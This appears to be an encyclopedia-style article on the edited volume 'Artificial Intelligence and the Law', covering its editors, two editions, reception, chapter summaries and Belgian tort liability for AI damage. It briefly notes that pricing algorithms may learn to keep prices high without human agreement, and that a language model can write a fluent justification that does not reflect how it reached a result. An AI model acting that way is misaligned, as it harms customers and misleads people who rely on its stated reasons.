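# Artificial Intelligence and the Law, edited by Jan De Bruyne and Cedric Vanleenhove

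## What is the book, who made it and how has it been received?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Law* is a collection of essays on how artificial intelligence affects Belgian law and the European Union law behind it. The Belgian legal scholars Jan De Bruyne and Cedric Vanleenhove (2021) edited it. Intersentia published the first edition, with 18 chapters, in February 2021 and a revised edition, with 20, in January 2023. Most chapters cover a single field, such as contract, tax, data protection or health care, and discuss how well its rules work for AI systems and robots. The longest is Chapter 14, by De Bruyne, Elias Van Gool and Thomas Gils, on who must pay when an AI system causes damage. The Portobello Bookshop lists the volume with the subtitle *A Belgian Perspective*, which is a fair description but does not appear on the title page.

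### Tort law, and who makes it

Tort law, or extra-contractual liability, determines when someone must compensate a person they have harmed, apart from any contract between them. For example, if a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist who has no contract with the company that runs it, the cyclist would have to claim compensation under tort law.

Under fault-based liability, the cyclist must prove that somebody behaved wrongly, for example that the operator ignored a warning or sent the robot out in weather it could not handle. Strict liability does not require wrongful behaviour, so a defendant who took every reasonable care may still have to pay. The cyclist must still typically prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

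Either way, the case depends on facts, and if nobody can establish them, the party with the burden of proof loses. That party is normally the victim. AI makes the burden harder to meet because it can be very difficult to find out why a system produced a given output. A victim may therefore have a good claim but be unable to prove it. This is why the book, which is about AI and Belgian law, gives so much space to a branch of law that long predates computers.

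When both editions appeared, the general Belgian rule on fault was in Articles 1382 and 1383 of the old Civil Code. Neither article defines fault. Schollaert and De Bruyne (2023) explain in *Voorstel Richtlijn AI-aansprakelijkheid*, a Dutch-language article on a proposed EU directive, that courts and scholars have supplied the meaning. A person commits a fault by breaking a specific rule of conduct or by falling short of the general duty of care. Belgian law also holds the custodian of a thing, meaning the person who controls it, strictly liable for the damage its defect causes.

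EU law takes effect in Belgium mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, are both regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state must write into its own law. Product liability, the strict liability of a producer for damage caused by a defect in its product, is based on a 1985 directive, which the EU replaced in 2024. A Belgian victim who sues the maker of a robot therefore relies on rules of European origin, while one who sues its careless user relies mostly on Belgian rules.

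The line between EU and national law has been moving. On 28 September 2022, a few months before the second edition came out, the European Commission proposed a revision of the product liability rules and an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Schollaert and De Bruyne show that the AI Liability Directive would have harmonised only some rules of evidence. Each country would have kept its own definitions of fault, damage and causation, and the directive would not have covered strict liability. They see this as respecting national law, but also see a danger that victims could fare differently depending on where they sued.

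Even this modest proposal fitted poorly with Belgian law. Schollaert and De Bruyne regard its definition of "duty of care" as the first implicit definition of fault in a European rule of this kind, and it seemed to them to confuse two kinds of fault that Belgian lawyers keep separate. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

### The editors

De Bruyne came to AI from research on certification. His doctorate, defended in September 2018, deals with the liability of third-party certifiers, firms that inspect products such as ships or medical devices and attest that they meet a standard. The question is whether a certifier owes anything to someone who gets hurt when its certificate is wrong. The list of publications in Leiden University's staff profile *Jan de Bruyne* includes a 2016 article with Vanleenhove on the certification scandal involving Poly Implant Prothèse, the French company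 that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It also includes a 2023 chapter by De Bruyne on certification in relation to AI and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.

According to Singapore Management University's profile *Jan De Bruyne*, he was a postdoctoral researcher on robots and tort law at Ghent University from October 2018 to October 2020. In October 2019 he also joined KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP), and a year later he became its research expert on tort law and AI. He also held a part-time assistant professorship at Leiden, one fifth of a full post. He is now Professor of IT Law at KU Leuven and head of CiTiP.

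Vanleenhove's background is in transnational law. He did a doctorate at Ghent, then postdoctoral research there in that field. When the first edition appeared, he was Secretary-General of the Flemish Sports Tribunal and a professor at the HEC Management School of the University of Liège. By the second edition, he also had a chair at Ghent. He did not write a chapter for either edition.

### How they chose the topics and the authors

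The editors say in their 2021 foreword that they chose topics that had already drawn attention from scholars and policymakers, such as tort law, consumer protection, human rights and data protection. The choice also depended on "the availability of researchers working on AI-related topics between April and October 2019". The table of contents therefore partly reflects who was working on AI in and around two law faculties at the time, and is not a ranking of the topics' importance. Neither edition, for instance, has a chapter on criminal law or on the use of AI by public authorities in general.

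The author notes in the first edition list 29 contributors. Fourteen were based mainly at KU Leuven and eight at Ghent University. None was based mainly at a French-speaking Belgian university, although Vanleenhove taught at one. Thirteen were doctoral candidates, and only two were professors of any rank. Three were practising lawyers, one of whom was also writing a doctorate. Two engineers and a programmer, all from the Erasmus University College in Brussels, wrote the opening chapter, which explains machine learning and neural networks to lawyers.

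Having so many doctoral candidates as contributors need not be a weakness, because in 2019 the people working full-time on AI and tax, or AI and arbitration, were quite likely to be writing a thesis about it. It does make outside review more important. The editors thank peer reviewers for assessing the chapters and giving feedback, but they do not name the reviewers or describe the procedure, so it is unclear how strict the review was.

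The foreword is mostly hopeful. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove write that AI systems are more accurate and efficient than humans, and they expect self-driving cars to reduce accidents and give elderly and disabled people more freedom to travel. They give one sentence to the possibility that AI might destroy humanity, with a footnote to *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, before turning to ethics. No chapter focuses on that possibility. The closest discussion is about a page in Chapter 1 on AI in "the more distant future".

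### From the first edition to the second

For the second edition, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2023) kept all 18 chapters and 29 authors from the first and added two chapters and seven authors. In the table, the first edition's page count and series come from the Library of the Finnish Parliament, and the second edition's come from the publisher, Intersentia. The other figures come from the contents pages and author notes.

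| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2021 | January 2023 |
| Chapters | 18 | 20 |
| Pages, without the front matter | 520 | 668 |
| Contributors | 29 | 36 |
| Doctoral candidates among them | 13 | 11 |
| Series | Centrum voor Verbintenissen- en Goederenrecht (a Ghent centre for the law of obligations and property), no. 4 | KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law Series |

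The change of series matches De Bruyne's move from Ghent to Leuven. The number of doctoral candidates fell mostly because people finished their doctorates. Four of the original 13 had done so by the second edition. One, Jozefien Vanherpe, was by then an assistant professor at KU Leuven, and another, Jakob Markus Werbrouck, was advising the Belgian pensions minister.

The new chapters account for 92 of the 148 extra pages. Chapter 19, by Christof Koolen and Bruno Van den Bosch, is about competition law, including the risk that pricing algorithms collude. Chapter 20 is about AI in the Belgian media and covers recommender systems, content moderation and deepfakes. Its four authors include Peggy Valcke, co-director of CiTiP, whom the editors thanked in the first foreword.

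The remaining 56 pages are spread unevenly over the old chapters. Chapter 3, on AI ethics and regulation, and Chapter 14, on tort law, grew most, by eight pages each. Much of the growth in Chapter 14 is in the general discussion of the burden of proof, which went from about two pages to about six. Four chapters did not grow. One of them explains AI to lawyers, and its headings are the same in both editions. These four chapters may still have been revised, but the 2023 volume is unlikely to be equally up to date throughout.

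Some changes are visible from the contents pages alone:

- The human rights chapter gained a co-author, Katerina Yordanova, and a passage on the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.
- The health care chapter gained a part on the AI Act, about three pages on transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. In January 2023 the Act was still a proposal.
- Three chapters have new titles. "Killer Robots" became "'LAWs' and the LAW", a pun on lethal autonomous weapons. The chapter on smart home assistants now opens with "AI in the Home", and the one on intellectual property went from "A Tale of Two Acronyms" to "Great Expectations", exchanging one Dickens joke for another.

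The editors also rewrote their account of how they chose the topics, removing the remark about which researchers were available in 2019. They still write that they applied "several criteria" but now name only one, how much attention a topic had already received.

There is no sign of a third edition. In spring 2026 the law bookseller Wildy still offered the second, printed on demand at £157, and showed nothing newer. It lists the first edition as out of print and refers buyers to the second.

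### Reception

No independent review of either edition has come to light. The praise in circulation comes from the book's publisher and editors. Intersentia, the publisher, calls it a "must-read" for legal scholars, practitioners and government officials, and the editors say the same in their foreword. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the book in an online collection, but uses the publisher's description. These sources show whom the book was meant for, but not whether those readers found it useful.

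The one clear case of the book being used in teaching is *AI Law and Policy*, an elective taught in English to bachelor students at Galatasaray University in Turkey. Its reading list includes five chapters from the 2021 edition. Chapters 1 (basic concepts of AI), 8 (data protection), 9 (intellectual property) and 14 (tort law) are weekly readings, and Chapter 3 (ethics and regulation) is supplementary. The list also includes a Cambridge handbook and several Springer volumes, and Chapter 14 is one of five readings for the week on liability. The course document cites the 2021 edition even though it dates from January 2026, three years after the revised edition came out. Four of the five chapters deal largely with general or European questions, which is probably what makes them usable in Istanbul, but Chapter 14 is mainly about Belgian tort law.

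It is unclear whether university courses in Belgium and the Netherlands use the book. Students in KU Leuven's *AI Ethics & Regulation* get an electronic reader of legal documents and research articles, and the public course description names no book. Leiden University keeps the required readings for *Law and Artificial Intelligence* on an internal platform. Either course could well include chapters from the collection. No course description that names the book has been found at Ghent.

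Besides the parliamentary library in Helsinki, Middle Tennessee State University has the first edition, as an e-book. These holdings suggest that the book has some reach outside Belgium, but a catalogue entry is weak evidence that anyone has read it.

Schollaert and the book's co-editor De Bruyne cite Chapter 14 in a footnote on earlier research into AI liability from a Belgian perspective. De Bruyne is an author of four of the five works in that footnote, so the citation is almost no evidence of the book's influence. It does suggest that few people were writing on the question in Belgium, which is why a chapter by three of them could matter to a Belgian lawyer advising a client.

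The law was changing quickly, which could have been reason enough for a second edition, so the new edition doesn't prove that the first did well in the classroom. A later book from Leuven, Nathalie Smuha's *The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, did start from teaching. Smuha writes in its *Acknowledgments* that the idea arose from a 2021 summer school on AI at KU Leuven, which far more people wanted to attend than could. De Bruyne wrote the handbook's chapter on tort liability with Wannes Ooms.

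## What do the chapters say about AI in different areas of law?

The other 19 chapters have no shared thesis, but most concern rules based on the assumption that a person signs the contract, invents the machine, does the work or decides the case. They examine how well such rules work once an AI system does part of the job.

### Concepts, innovation and ethics

In Chapter 1, Rembrandt Devillé, Nico Sergeyssels and Catherine Middag begin with the problem of defining AI. Herbosch cites them in *The diligent use of AI systems* when he notes that no uniform definition exists. Chapter 3, by Michiel Fierens, Stephanie Rossello and Ellen Wauters, surveys the worldwide debate on AI ethics and regulation. Nearly half of it covers current trends in governance, and that half has probably become outdated fastest, because the EU adopted its AI Act the year after the second edition came out.

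Chapter 2 is more contentious, and none of its headings mentions AI. In *Different Models of Innovation and Their Relation to Law*, Delmotte (2021) considers what governments should do to help companies bring new products and methods to market. Nearly all EU member states give tax relief for research and development. The usual justification is that companies invest too little in research because rivals copy their inventions and take part of the benefit, so the state should offset this by taxing them less.

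Delmotte calls the empirical record of these incentives dubious, and then objects to them in principle. The objection comes from institutional economics, the study of how rules and customs shape markets:

1. Innovation arises within the market, as people try things out, and nobody can predict it.
2. To give relief to the right companies, the state would have to know who the innovators are.
3. To give the right amount, it would also have to know how large the benefit should be.
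4. The state lacks this information, so it does better to maintain secure, stable and general rules of property and contract.

This is most persuasive against schemes in which officials pick promising companies. It is weaker against a flat credit for all research spending, because the company chooses the project and the tax office only checks the expense, though someone still has to define research. The alternative, stable property rules, has a weakness too, because rivals can copy an idea unless the rules include something like patents, and then the state again decides what counts as an invention.

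### Courts and arbitration

*Quantitative Legal Prediction* (Van Der Haegen, 2021) discusses software that uses past cases to estimate how a new one will end. Two of its four examples, COMPAS in the United States and HART in England, estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The others are Case Law Analytics, a French service that estimates the likely outcomes of a lawsuit, and Prometea, which prosecutors in Buenos Aires developed to draft legal opinions. COMPAS and HART come from criminal justice, although the chapter is about civil procedure, where Van Der Haegen says successful applications are still "few and far between".

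Some of his objections, such as bias and lack of transparency, apply to any predictive model, but others are specific to law. Courts do not apply law by predetermined rules, and the law changes, so old judgments can be a poor guide. He also warns that a prediction becomes "normative" if judges start to follow it, because it then acts as a rule that no legislature passed.

Belgium had almost no initiatives of this kind when Van Der Haegen wrote, and he ends by discussing the publication of Belgian judgments by courts and commercial publishers. *Quantitative legal prediction as a dispute resolution mechanism*, a 2023 article in the *European Review of Private Law*, notes that the legal system produces a massive amount of data. However, software can learn only from judgments it can get, so unpublished ones are of little use to anyone building a prediction tool.

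The shortage is worse in arbitration, where the parties agree to have one or more private arbitrators, rather than a court, decide their dispute. The decision, called an award, is binding. Ongenae (2021), in *AI Arbitrators … 'Does Not Compute'*, accepts that AI can already help analyse contracts, draft submissions and sort documents, but doubts that it could be the arbitrator.

Four of his reasons concern data. There are too few awards to train a good system, and arbitration data is unsuitable for training one. A system trained on old cases most likely could not handle new or unique issues. It would also repeat the mistakes in earlier awards.

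The other four are legal. Arbitration law assumes a human arbitrator. It also requires arbitrators to be independent and impartial, and it is unclear what that would mean for software. The formal requirements for an award currently exclude an AI arbitrator. Arbitrators also have a duty to give reasons.

The data argument is much weaker now. It applies to a system that learns mainly from awards, but a large language model first learns from an enormous amount of general text and may then need relatively few awards. Current models also handle many problems that do not appear in their training data. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases. An institution with its own archive can evidently find enough data for one narrow type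 of dispute. Such a system may still copy old mistakes, and training it on past reasoning could make this more likely.

The legal argument has held up much better. In the American service, a human arbitrator reviews the system's draft and issues the award. Kessler concludes in *Can AI be an arbitrator?* that England's Arbitration Act 1996 would probably not recognise a decision by an AI arbitrator. English courts might recognise an AI award made under foreign law, but the losing party could resist on grounds of public policy. Parties could also agree by contract to accept an AI's decision, but they would not have the enforcement that comes with arbitration. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes two tracks for using AI while keeping awards enforceable under the New York Convention, the treaty on recognising foreign awards. On the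 first track, human arbitrators remain fully responsible.

Whether the law should require a human decision-maker is a separate question. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) defends adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment and considers two objections. One is that if a system's decision is as good as a competent tribunal's, its origin should not matter. Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis argued this in a 2020 paper, which Varesis presented on an Oxford law blog in *What is an Arbitration?* (2020). The other is that human judges are often opaque too, and may find their reasons after they decide. This second objection weakens Ongenae's point about reasons, because a language model can also write a fluent justification that does not reflect how it reached the result. If the law accepts such justifications from people, it needs another ground for rejecting them from machines.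 Responsibility is the better ground, since a party can challenge or remove an arbitrator who behaves badly.

In practice, it may be hard to enforce the line between AI helping an arbitrator and AI deciding the case. Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, lists uses of AI in arbitration that include legal research, drafting and predicting outcomes. An arbitrator who uses it for all three and signs the result has met the formal requirements while deciding very little. New Law Journal's *AI arbitrators on the horizon* reports Kessler's concern that a ban could encourage arbitrators to use AI covertly in this way.

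### Human rights, weapons and data protection

In Chapter 6, Charline Daelman and Katerina Yordanova examine the opportunities and risks of AI in ten areas of human rights, from the right to life to the right to a clean and healthy environment. They give most attention to discrimination, with examples such as the treatment of Uyghurs in China and online job advertisements that disadvantage one sex. They propose human rights as the ethical framework for AI.

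Van Severen and Vander Maelen (2021), in *Killer Robots*, are less hopeful about the use of AI in war. They test autonomous weapons against two principles of international humanitarian law: distinction, which requires a force to tell fighters from civilians, and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They also examine how far the law lets humans delegate killing to machines, and what safeguards apply when a machine selects a target. Their discussion of actual weapons focuses on the United States and China.

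In Chapter 8, Carl Vander Maelen, Eva Lievens, Ingrida Milkaite and Judith Vermeulen apply the GDPR to smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa. They call children "invisible" data subjects. An adult normally sets up the device, but it also picks up the voices of children in the house and their visiting friends.

### Intellectual property, tax and work

In Chapter 9, Jozefien Vanherpe separates the question of how patents and copyright protect AI technology from whether they protect what an AI system produces. In discussing AI output, she deals with authorship and inventorship before ownership. This order makes sense because deciding that a machine is not an author does not settle which human, if any, owns what it produced.

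In Chapter 10, Dina Scornos covers the tax reliefs that Belgian companies using robots may claim, including deductions for investment and for income from innovation. Delmotte argues against this kind of incentive in Chapter 2. Scornos then considers a robot tax, for which legislators would first have to define a robot and then choose between taxing its use and taxing the robot itself. She also discusses international tax, including whether a smart robot can give a foreign company a taxable presence in a country.

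Two chapters deal with work and job loss. In Chapter 11, on labour law, Simon Taes uses the "dark factory", a plant so automated that it needs no lighting, to illustrate robotisation. He considers the safety and mental health of people who work beside robots, their responsibility for those robots, and the privacy and discrimination problems that arise when software makes decisions about staff.

Werbrouck (2021), in *The Hypothesis of Technological Unemployment Caused by AI-Driven Automation*, supposes that automation causes mass unemployment and works out what would happen to social security. Belgian social security developed around employment, which affects who qualifies for benefits and helps to justify treating them as a right. Mass unemployment would therefore threaten the system's justification as well as its eligibility rules, and extra funding alone would not solve that.

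### Contracts: the tool, the person and the slave's purse

In Chapter 13, *AI in Belgian Contract Law*, Appelmans, Herbosch and Verheye (2021) think Belgian contract law is "by no means ready" for even a simple AI tool that books flights. In their opening example, a traveller wants to fly from Brussels to Windhoek, in Namibia, for less than €1,000, and the tool compares flights and books one without asking again. They ask what happens if it books a flight to Cape Town instead.

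One standard solution is to treat the tool as a means of communication, like a telephone, so that the booking counts as the traveller's own statement. But the traveller never wanted to go to Cape Town, so the authors examine what Belgian law does when a person's expressed will differs from their actual will, and when consent is defective. If those rules help the traveller, the contract is set aside and the airline has an empty seat; otherwise the traveller pays for a useless ticket.

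Herbosch explains in a separate article why this is harder than with an ordinary machine. A vending machine's programmer decides exactly which coin and button release which drink, whereas the programmer of a machine-learning system writes rules by which the system works out its own response. Even a well-programmed system can produce the wrong one. A user who wants to annul the resulting contract may therefore have to show that it was diligent to rely on the system.

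The other standard solution is to give the system legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. The tool could then make the contract for itself, leaving the airline with a claim against software that may own nothing. Or it could act as the traveller's representative, under a mandate. A representative who goes beyond the mandate does not normally bind the person represented, so the airline would again bear the loss. However, the traveller is bound if there is an apparent mandate, meaning that the airline could reasonably believe the tool had authority.

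Each approach tends to leave one side with the whole loss. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove say the chapter aims to spread the risk of a faulty contract more evenly. It draws on Roman law to do this. A Roman slave, or a son under his father's authority, could not own property, but the master or father could entrust him with a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. People who traded with the slave could generally sue the master only up to the value of the fund.

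Suppose the traveller gives the booking tool a fund of €1,000 and it buys a ticket for €1,500. The airline can collect €1,000 and loses the other €500. Both sides lose something, but each can work out its worst case beforehand. The slave was not a legal person, so a legislature could borrow the idea without making software a legal person.

However, the fund divides large losses better than small ones. If the ticket to Cape Town costs €800, the fund covers all of it and the traveller is no better off than under the communication theory. Airlines would also need a way to check how much money a tool's fund holds before they accept a booking, and users would have a reason to keep the fund small. The idea looks more useful for businesses that trade repeatedly through software than for someone booking one holiday.

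### Insurance, consumers and health care

In Chapter 15, Jeffrey Amankwah discusses car insurers that use telematics devices to record how customers drive. Closer tracking lets insurers match premiums to individual drivers, but it also reduces the subsidy that careful drivers pay to riskier ones and could leave some people uninsurable. Skander Bennis covers consumer law more generally in Chapter 17, including personalised advertising and prices.

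In Chapter 18, Wannes Buelens answers the fear that AI will dehumanise medicine by pointing to existing safeguards in Belgian law. Only qualified people may provide health care, and patients have a right to information and must consent to treatment. It is less obvious how far the right to information extends. Buelens considers, for example, whether a doctor must tell a patient about an AI treatment that only another hospital offers.

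### Credit scores

Before granting a loan, a lender in the EU must assess whether the consumer can repay it. In *AI and Creditworthiness Assessments*, Goetghebuer (2021) notes that lenders can meet this duty using automated scoring with little or no human involvement. She explains how scoring works and what consumers may gain or lose from it. She then considers whether scoring counts as responsible lending and whether the Consumer Credit Directive, as it then stood, fully protected borrowers.

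That 2008 directive relied heavily on informing consumers so they could choose sensibly. Information about interest rates does little to help someone whom a computer has turned down without explanation. Data protection law also had a gap. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but a scoring agency could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

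The EU Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. Moloney (2024) explains in *Navigating the Crossroads* that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the agency has to comply with Article 22. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

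Meanwhile the EU replaced the directive with a new one, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Muller, in slides on the reform, lists the main changes for credit checks:

- Consumers have a right to human intervention when a lender automates the decision.
- Lenders may not use sensitive personal data, such as health data, or data from social media.
- Consumers can have wrong data in databases corrected.

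The EU has in effect answered Goetghebuer's second question by deciding that the old directive was not enough, but the new one may not be enough either. Muller notes that Germany's draft law left the duty to explain credit decisions unspecified and the use of bank account data uncertain. A deeper problem, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, is that a system may reproduce a bias without its designers realising. Human intervention does little good if the human sees only a low score and confirms it. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and its requirements may help once they apply, because they cover how a company builds and monitors the system as well as what it tells the rejected borrower.

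### Competition and the media

Pricing software can track competitors' prices online and respond immediately. If several companies' programs learn that keeping prices high is profitable, customers may pay more even though no manager has spoken to a rival. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, but it does not stop a company from adapting independently to what others charge. In Chapter 19, Christof Koolen and Bruno Van den Bosch ask what a competition authority can do if a company replies that its pricing system is a black box.

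They argue that the box can be opened, at least in principle. An algorithm performs a series of steps that a person could also carry out. Some systems seem unpredictable because they use random numbers, but a computer usually generates these from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Many layers and repetitions make the calculation longer but not mysterious. An authority with the program, the seed and the input data could therefore run it again and trace how it arrived at a price. The chapter includes a coded example about a market for grenadine syrup. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove write that being able to retrace the steps "offers some solace" to competition authorities.

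Retracing a program's calculations offers only some solace, because the company must have kept the exact version of the program and the data, and a system that keeps learning may change every day. An investigator could also reproduce millions of multiplications in a neural network and still not know why the price went up. Even a full explanation might show only that the program reacted sensibly to its rivals, which is legal. Retracing is most useful against a company that claims nobody could have foreseen the result, since the authority can run the program under similar conditions and see whether the result keeps happening.

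Chapter 20, by Noémie Krack, Marie Beudels, Peggy Valcke and Aleksandra Kuczerawy, focuses on Belgium more than the other later chapters do. Belgium divides power over the media between the federal state and its language communities, so different authorities may be responsible for different parts of the same problem. The chapter has about seven pages on the national rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, but only about a page each on those for recommender systems and content moderation. The victim of a deepfake is usually much easier to identify than the victim of a news feed, and can rely on older law on matters such as reputation and a person's image.

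## When does Belgian law make the user or owner of an AI system pay for damage?

In Chapter 14, *Tort Law and Damage Caused by AI Systems* (2021), De Bruyne, Van Gool and Gils ask how well liability rules work when systems act with some autonomy and it is hard to trace why they acted as they did. They begin by describing several accidents. A Tesla on autopilot could not tell a white trailer from the bright sky and crashed, with fatal results. A self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian in Arizona, who died in hospital. A surgical robot in Philadelphia malfunctioned during a prostate operation and badly injured the patient. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and she had to call for emergency help.

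The discussion of liability in the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* starts with fault, continues with product liability and the custodian's liability for defective things, and ends with damage, causation and legal personality. Fault takes up 18 pages and the custodian's liability about seven, although the custodian's liability is often the better way for someone injured by a machine to get compensation.

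Broadly, the user of an AI system pays if they broke a legal rule or were careless. The custodian, who is usually the owner, pays if a defect in a tangible thing caused the damage, however careful they were. Since 1 January 2025 both rules have been in Book 6 of the new Civil Code, which replaced the old articles on tort, though these still govern earlier accidents. Even the 2023 version of Chapter 14 predates the change, but much of the old law carries over.

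De Rey (2025) observes in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* that the legislature paid little attention to AI in the reform, and that the papers prepared for parliament mention AI only once, in connection with product liability.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy in Ghent owns a delivery robot that swerves across the pavement, knocks over a passer-by and breaks her wrist. She wants the pharmacy to pay for the damage.

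### Breaking a specific rule

Article 6.6 of the new code keeps both kinds of fault that the courts had developed: breaking a specific rule and breaching the general duty of care. A specific rule is usually easier for a victim to use. If it says exactly what someone must do, breaking it is a fault, and the victim does not have to show that a careful person would have acted differently. Ignorance of the rule is an excuse only if any reasonable person could have made the same mistake.

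Suppose the city limits pavement robots to 6 km/h and the pharmacy had set its robot to 10. The passer-by can then prove that the pharmacy was at fault. The opacity of the robot's software hardly matters for this, because the fault lies in the speed the pharmacy set. She must still show that the excess speed caused the injury.

The AI Act could provide such rules. Schollaert and De Bruyne give an example based on the draft Act, in which a provider sets up no risk management system for a high-risk AI system. Under Belgian law, that omission would be a fault without further proof of carelessness.

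However, some rules only restate the duty of care. Schollaert and De Bruyne mention a permit that required a business to combat dust, smoke and smells by suitable means, as part of responsible operation. A court applying such a rule still has to work out what a careful business would have done. Similarly, one of the AI Act's main duties for organisations that use high-risk systems is to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use, and a judge has to decide what was appropriate. The Act may therefore help the passer-by less against the pharmacy than it first seems to.

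The AI Act's high-risk duties also cannot help her yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Not every delivery robot will count as high-risk, either. In the meantime, a court could use the Act's requirements as a guide to what careful companies do, but it would be applying the general duty of care.

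Compliance with the AI Act will not be a complete defence. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, has held that railway companies building unguarded level crossings must meet the general duty of care as well as the regulations. A provider that meets every requirement of the Act could likewise be at fault, though it would have a good argument if further precautions would have cost a lot and prevented little damage.

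### Falling short of the duty of care

If the pharmacy broke no specific rule, the passer-by has to show that it did not behave as a prudent and reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. The court can take the defendant's profession and experience into account, but not their character or intelligence. Article 6.6 now also lists factors for judges to consider, most of which they already used:

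- whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable
- what it would have cost, in money and effort, to prevent it
- the state of technology and scientific knowledge at the time
- good professional practice

The last of these could give some legal weight to technical standards and ethics guidelines that are voluntary on paper.

Users of AI can be careless in two main ways. The first is to use the system where it is unsuitable. The pharmacy might have sent the robot out in snow despite a warning in the manual, or kept using it after customers reported near misses. Herbosch notes that whether using a system was diligent matters in contract law as well as tort. The second is to supervise the system badly. An employee watching the camera feed might have failed to press stop, or might have pressed it needlessly and left the robot in the path of a bicycle. The pharmacy would have to pay for damage caused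 by the employee's fault too, because employers are liable for faults their staff commit at work.

A victim can prove most of this with witnesses, emails and a weather report. Proving that the company that built the software or runs it remotely was careless is much harder. Schollaert and De Bruyne point out that a producer's choices can be seen only through a system that is non-human, opaque and possibly autonomous, while the legal standard describes a careful human being. An expert may be able to establish that the robot mistook the passer-by for a shadow, but not whether better testing would have revealed the problem.

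Foreseeability causes the most trouble in theory. A defendant is at fault under the general duty only if they could reasonably have foreseen that their conduct might cause some kind of damage. De Bruyne, Boes and Van Gool discuss this requirement in relation to the autonomy of AI systems in their slides *De regulering van artificiële intelligentie*, from around 2022. If even the developers could not predict what the robot would do, the pharmacy can argue that it could not either. The opposing argument is that anyone who uses a self-learning system should know that it may develop harmful behaviour, so some damage is always foreseeable.

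The opposing argument is more convincing for machines that move among people. The law does not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact damage, the victim or the extent of the harm. A pharmacy that puts a heavy robot on a pavement can foresee that it may run into somebody, whatever goes wrong inside the software. The pharmacy's argument is better when the kind of harm is new. The first owners of robot vacuum cleaners could hardly have foreseen that one would suck in someone's hair, but owners who had read about the South Korean accident could. As more incidents become public, fewer users will be able to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

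But even if the second argument went too far, and foreseeing some damage were enough for every AI system, a victim would still have to show that the pharmacy failed to take a reasonable precaution, because almost any activity can foreseeably hurt someone.

Book 6 also appears to have dropped the subjective element of fault. Under the old articles, a person who behaved wrongly was at fault only if they had also acted of their own free will and been able to judge the consequences. Article 6.6 does not mention this requirement. Some Belgian scholars think this changes little, because similar considerations still count as excuses. The change makes hardly any difference for a pharmacy with adult staff.

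One of those excuses, force majeure, could matter a good deal for AI. Under Article 6.7, a person is not liable for fault if it was impossible for them to comply with the rule. Courts consider whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but it no longer has to be both. Someone supervising a self-driving car that suddenly runs a red light might therefore escape liability in the same way as a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel. The excuse fails if the impossibility was the person's own fault, for example because they had switched off the warnings. Even so, the less predictable a system is, the easier it may be for its user to avoid paying, which is an awkward result.

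### Who has to prove it

Article 8.4 of the Civil Code requires a person who makes a claim to prove the facts behind it, so the passer-by must show that the pharmacy was at fault. In their slides, De Bruyne and colleagues suggest, with a question mark, that this is almost impossible in AI cases because victims lack the expertise and the information.

A Belgian judge can shift the burden to the other party, but Article 8.4 sets strict conditions:

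1. The judge must first order all useful investigations and make sure that the parties cooperate.
2. These steps must have failed to produce enough evidence.
3. The circumstances must be exceptional, and applying the normal rule must be manifestly unreasonable.
4. The judge must give specific reasons for the decision.

In the pharmacy case, the court would start by ordering the pharmacy to hand over the robot's logs and appointing an expert. If the logs were useless and the expert could not explain the swerve, the judge could require the pharmacy to prove that it had been careful. Judges would probably not do this often. Opacity is an ordinary feature of modern AI, so a defendant can argue that it is not exceptional. The victim can reply that the court should compare her position with that of other accident victims, who can normally find out what hit them and why.

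Article 8.6 is less drastic and may be more useful. It allows a party to prove that a fact is likely, rather than reasonably certain, if the nature of the fact makes certain proof impossible or unreasonable to demand. The passer-by still bears the burden of proof, but it is lighter.

Schollaert and De Bruyne warn that a victim who obtains the evidence must also understand it, which is difficult with technical documents about an AI system. They cite a proposal that companies should provide the information in language lay people can follow, and add that this would also help judges.

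### The custodian of a defective thing

The passer-by can avoid most of these problems by suing the pharmacy as custodian of the robot. In 1904, the Court of Cassation followed a French judgment and derived this liability from the end of a sentence in the Napoleonic code. Industrial machines were causing more accidents, and victims often could not prove that anybody had been careless. The liability also suits robots rather well.

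The current rule, Article 6.16, makes the custodian of a tangible thing strictly liable for damage caused by a defect in it (quoted in full in Thiry, *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*). The passer-by still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused her injury, but the pharmacy cannot defend itself by showing that it trained its staff and installed every update.

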